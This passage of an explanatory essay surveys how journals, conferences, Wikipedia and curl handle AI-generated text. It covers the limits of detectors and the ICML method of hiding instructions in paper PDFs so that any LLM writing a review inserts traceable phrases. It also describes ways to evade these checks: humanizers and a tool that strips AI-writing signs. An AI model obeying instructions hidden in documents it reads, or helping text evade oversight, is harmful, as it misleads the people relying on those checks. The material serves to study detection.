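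Checking for fabricated references catches few AI-written papers. College Help Guide, a student advice site, cites an audit that found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. The site calls this a twelvefold increase, but its own figures give about tenfold, so I would treat them as rough. At the 2026 rate, about 36 of 10,000 papers would include a fabricated reference. If AI wrote 1,000 of the 10,000, a perfect reference check would catch at most 36 of them, while the detector would catch 900. However, the reference check wouldn't flag any paper whose references were all real.

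Innocent co-authors could still be suspended, though Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv holds co-authors jointly responsible only if they agreed to be listed, and that it would ask a collaboration of thousands to identify the member at fault. After a year's suspension, authors can apply for reinstatement. In some cases, arXiv then accepts only their peer-reviewed work, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

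Authors can adapt by looking up every reference before they submit. Replacing an invented source with a real one that supports the claim fixes the paper. But authors could also cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim, or delete the reference and keep the claim. A moderator who checks only whether the references exist would pass all three versions.

arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report any that it misses. Its staff and volunteer moderators still have to review the papers it holds back, and Sigurðsson describes the growing number of these as a major strain. New tools also go out of date quickly as AI changes and users react to arXiv's measures. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), but warned that arXiv may be unable to police it at scale.

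ICLR, a machine-learning conference, combined the two approaches for its 2026 meeting. Its organizers announced that they would reject papers that used an LLM extensively without disclosing it, which is a rule about origin. But they used AI detectors only to choose papers for closer checking, and promised to act only if a senior researcher overseeing the reviews found concrete evidence, such as a fabricated reference.

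In the example with 10,000 papers, these researchers would have to check 990. The 90 innocent authors would face no penalty unless their papers had such problems. An author who broke the rule by secretly using AI, but checked the paper carefully, would probably go unpunished.

ICLR applied the same standard to reviews. Reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. The organizers asked authors who received such a review to report it and supply evidence, so those authors had to do some of the checking.

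### Reviewers who promised not to use AI

ICML, another machine-learning conference, tested directly for AI-written reviews. For its 2026 meeting, some reviewers agreed not to use LLMs at all, while others could use them to understand a paper or polish a review. One reason for the stricter option, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*, is that some authors don't want anyone to feed their papers to an LLM. A check for errors can't protect those authors, because an AI-written review could be accurate.

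In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe how they caught people who broke the agreement. They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told any LLM writing a review to include two particular phrases. For each paper, they picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14.4 billion pairs.

A human reviewer is very unlikely to use both phrases by chance. If a review contains 20 phrases from the list, they form 190 pairs, and the chance that one of those is the pair hidden in the paper is about one in 76 million. An ordinary detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 800 of ICML's roughly 80,000 reviews even if people had written them all. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had found the hidden instruction and was only mentioning it.

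The method caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their authors had designated reviewers who broke the rule. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the method had flagged more than half of each person's reviews.

Co-authors who had done nothing wrong could have a paper rejected, because ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organizers to reject all of an offending reviewer's submissions regardless of merit. The organizers also had to find replacement reviewers for some papers.

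The hidden instructions were publicly known for almost all of the review period, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions are easy to get around. They may catch only reviewers who give an LLM the PDF and paste in its answer. In tests, most LLMs followed the instructions more than 80% of the time, but not always, so even those reviewers could escape detection. The real number of violations was therefore probably higher than 795. A lower count next year wouldn't prove that fewer reviewers were using LLMs.

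Agarwal and colleagues did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) examines the view that a review should be judged by its quality rather than by how much of it a human typed, and finds this view plausible but under-examined. That approach would suit an editor who only wants good criticism, but it wouldn't help authors who object to an LLM reading their unpublished work.

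### Wikipedia's rules and its list of signs

In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors authorized administrators to quickly delete some AI-generated articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that they did so because people could generate bogus articles faster than editors could remove them.

Wikipedia's deletion rule G15 relies on only the most objective signs of AI use, typically a chatbot's message to its user left in the page. According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, a high score from an AI detector is not a valid reason for deletion under G15.

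In March 2026, Wikipedia editors banned LLM-generated content from new and existing articles. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that more than 40 editors discussed the ban and overwhelmingly supported it. People can still ask an LLM to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the LLM adds no content of its own.

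Checking an article's sources takes much longer than generating the article. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content moves that work to whoever wants to keep the text. Once editors establish that a user has a history of adding AI text, they can undo a series of that user's edits without reviewing each one, if the edits match the timing and pattern of the likely AI edits and certain other conditions hold.

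Anyone can restore the text if they first check its content and sources and take responsibility for it. So evidence of AI use determines which text needs checking, and that text can return only if it passes an error check. Some accurate text will stay deleted because nobody has time to check it.

Wikipedia's advice page also lists the phrases and formatting that chatbots tend to use. It advises editors against fixing only these signs, because that could make AI text harder to detect while leaving more serious problems in place.

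In January 2026, an entrepreneur turned the list into a rewriting tool. Edwards (2026), in *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*, reports that the tool gives Claude 24 of the listed patterns and tells it to avoid them. Within days, more than 1,600 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Removing the signs may not improve an article. The advice page gives the example of an LLM describing the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" as "a revolutionary titan of industry". The rewriting tool could replace that description with a plainer one, such as "an important businessman", but the text would still omit the invention, and the tool can't restore that fact without another source.

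### Floods of security reports

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for reports of security flaws. In *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes what happened when people began sending in whatever a chatbot told them.

 

One report from May 2025 described a flaw in a function that curl doesn't contain and included faked output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting running programs. Stenberg spent far too long on it. Faked evidence can fool a maintainer who only reads the report, so someone has to test the reported flaw.

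Stenberg first tried to discourage AI use. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

But by April, almost every report involved AI and most were very good, according to Stenberg's blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The table combines his figures with those in Brockmeier's account of his talk, with the number of reports before 2025 indexed to 100.

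| Period | Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 100 | about 17 | about 83 |
| 2025 | about 200 | 7–10 | 190–193 |
| Spring 2026 | about 400 | 60–64 | 336–340 |

By these rough estimates, the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities recovered, but maintainers still had to deal with about three-quarters more reports that weren't vulnerabilities than in 2025. Some of those identified ordinary bugs worth fixing.

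Better AI tools are more likely than the end of payments to be the main reason for the improvement. Stenberg saw little change in the first few days after the payments ended, and people from more than 25 other projects told him they had noticed the same trend. More reports now pass curl's checks because more of the flaws they describe are real, and a monitor that rejected AI-written reports would reject nearly all of them.

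The maintainers still do most of the work of assessing reports. They took no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that they could rest. In October, they began asking people to report less severe flaws in public, partly so that outsiders could help assess them.

### When the origin is what matters

An error check can't replace an origin check when a text is supposed to show something about its writer, such as what a student can do without help. Ansari cites a trial of nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in which unguided access to AI improved their math practice results but lowered their scores on an exam taken without it.

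*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested whether detectors could help, using 642 abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The researchers had an AI either improve each abstract's prose or write a new abstract from the article, then ran the results through a humanizer. The table shows how many abstracts each detector flagged.

| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
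|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals from 2023–2025, AI use unknown | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Older originals with AI-improved prose | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Recent originals with AI-improved prose | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| All AI versions after humanizing | 1.5–3.4% | 3.9–4.0% |

On these figures, a student who has an AI improve an essay they wrote themselves runs a much higher risk of being flagged than one who humanizes an essay written entirely by AI. But the AI was told to rewrite the prose and make it sound more human, not just correct its grammar. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labeled only about 3% of AI-polished peer reviews as AI, so students who use AI for light proofreading are probably safer than the table suggests. The study also used published abstracts rather than student essays, and didn't check whether humanizing preserved their meaning.

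Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent original abstracts in theology and 2.1% of those in chemistry. The study links high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, but these can't fully explain the theology result, because Pangram flagged none of the older theology abstracts. Theologians may have used AI more than chemists did, but nobody recorded which abstracts were written with it.

Many universities have stopped relying on detectors. Ansari reviewed 55 policy documents, mostly from universities, and 23 took a position on detection. Sixteen rejected detectors, five allowed them only as an indicator, and one required them. The sample leans heavily toward the UK, and one researcher coded it with AI help, so it doesn't show how common these policies are worldwide.

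The alternative is to watch students work, in a supervised exam, an oral exam or a practical test. The examiner then sees how the student reached the answer instead of inferring it from the text. Ansari recommends this for only part of a degree, alongside assignments that allow AI. Asking students to declare their AI use seems less reliable, since the limited evidence suggests many don't complete the declaration.

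Origin also matters in personal testimony, such as a witness statement or an applicant's account of their own life. An AI could write an accurate statement from a few notes, but a reader could no longer treat the wording and emphasis as the person's own.

Universities can't easily supervise admissions essays, and each applicant usually submits several. Submitting more essays raises an applicant's chance of being wrongly flagged, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. If a detector wrongly and independently flags 1% of essays, an honest applicant who submits five has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag.

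Some writers instead pay for a certificate that a person wrote their work. The Reuters Institute describes one such service, ProudlyHuman, which asks for a declaration and then runs several AI detectors. If a text fails, the company says only that it could not confirm human authorship, without accusing the writer of using AI. But an AI-written text that passes gets a certificate, which gives people a new reason to evade the detectors.

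Detectors are better suited to large collections of text, where nobody faces a penalty. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, used two detectors to estimate the minimum amount of AI text in new Wikipedia pages. They were concerned partly about how such text affects language models trained on web data. Checking the pages for errors wouldn't solve this problem, because a developer who wants human writing has no use for an AI article, even an accurate one.

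Suppose a developer uses the detector from the start of this section to filter 10,000 documents, 1,000 of them AI-written. The filter removes 900 AI documents and 90 human ones, which reduces AI text from 10% of the collection to 1.1%. Losing 90 human documents does far less harm than falsely accusing 90 authors. But if the false alarms are as uneven as in the earlier example, the filter discards about 9% of one group's writing and almost none of everyone else's.
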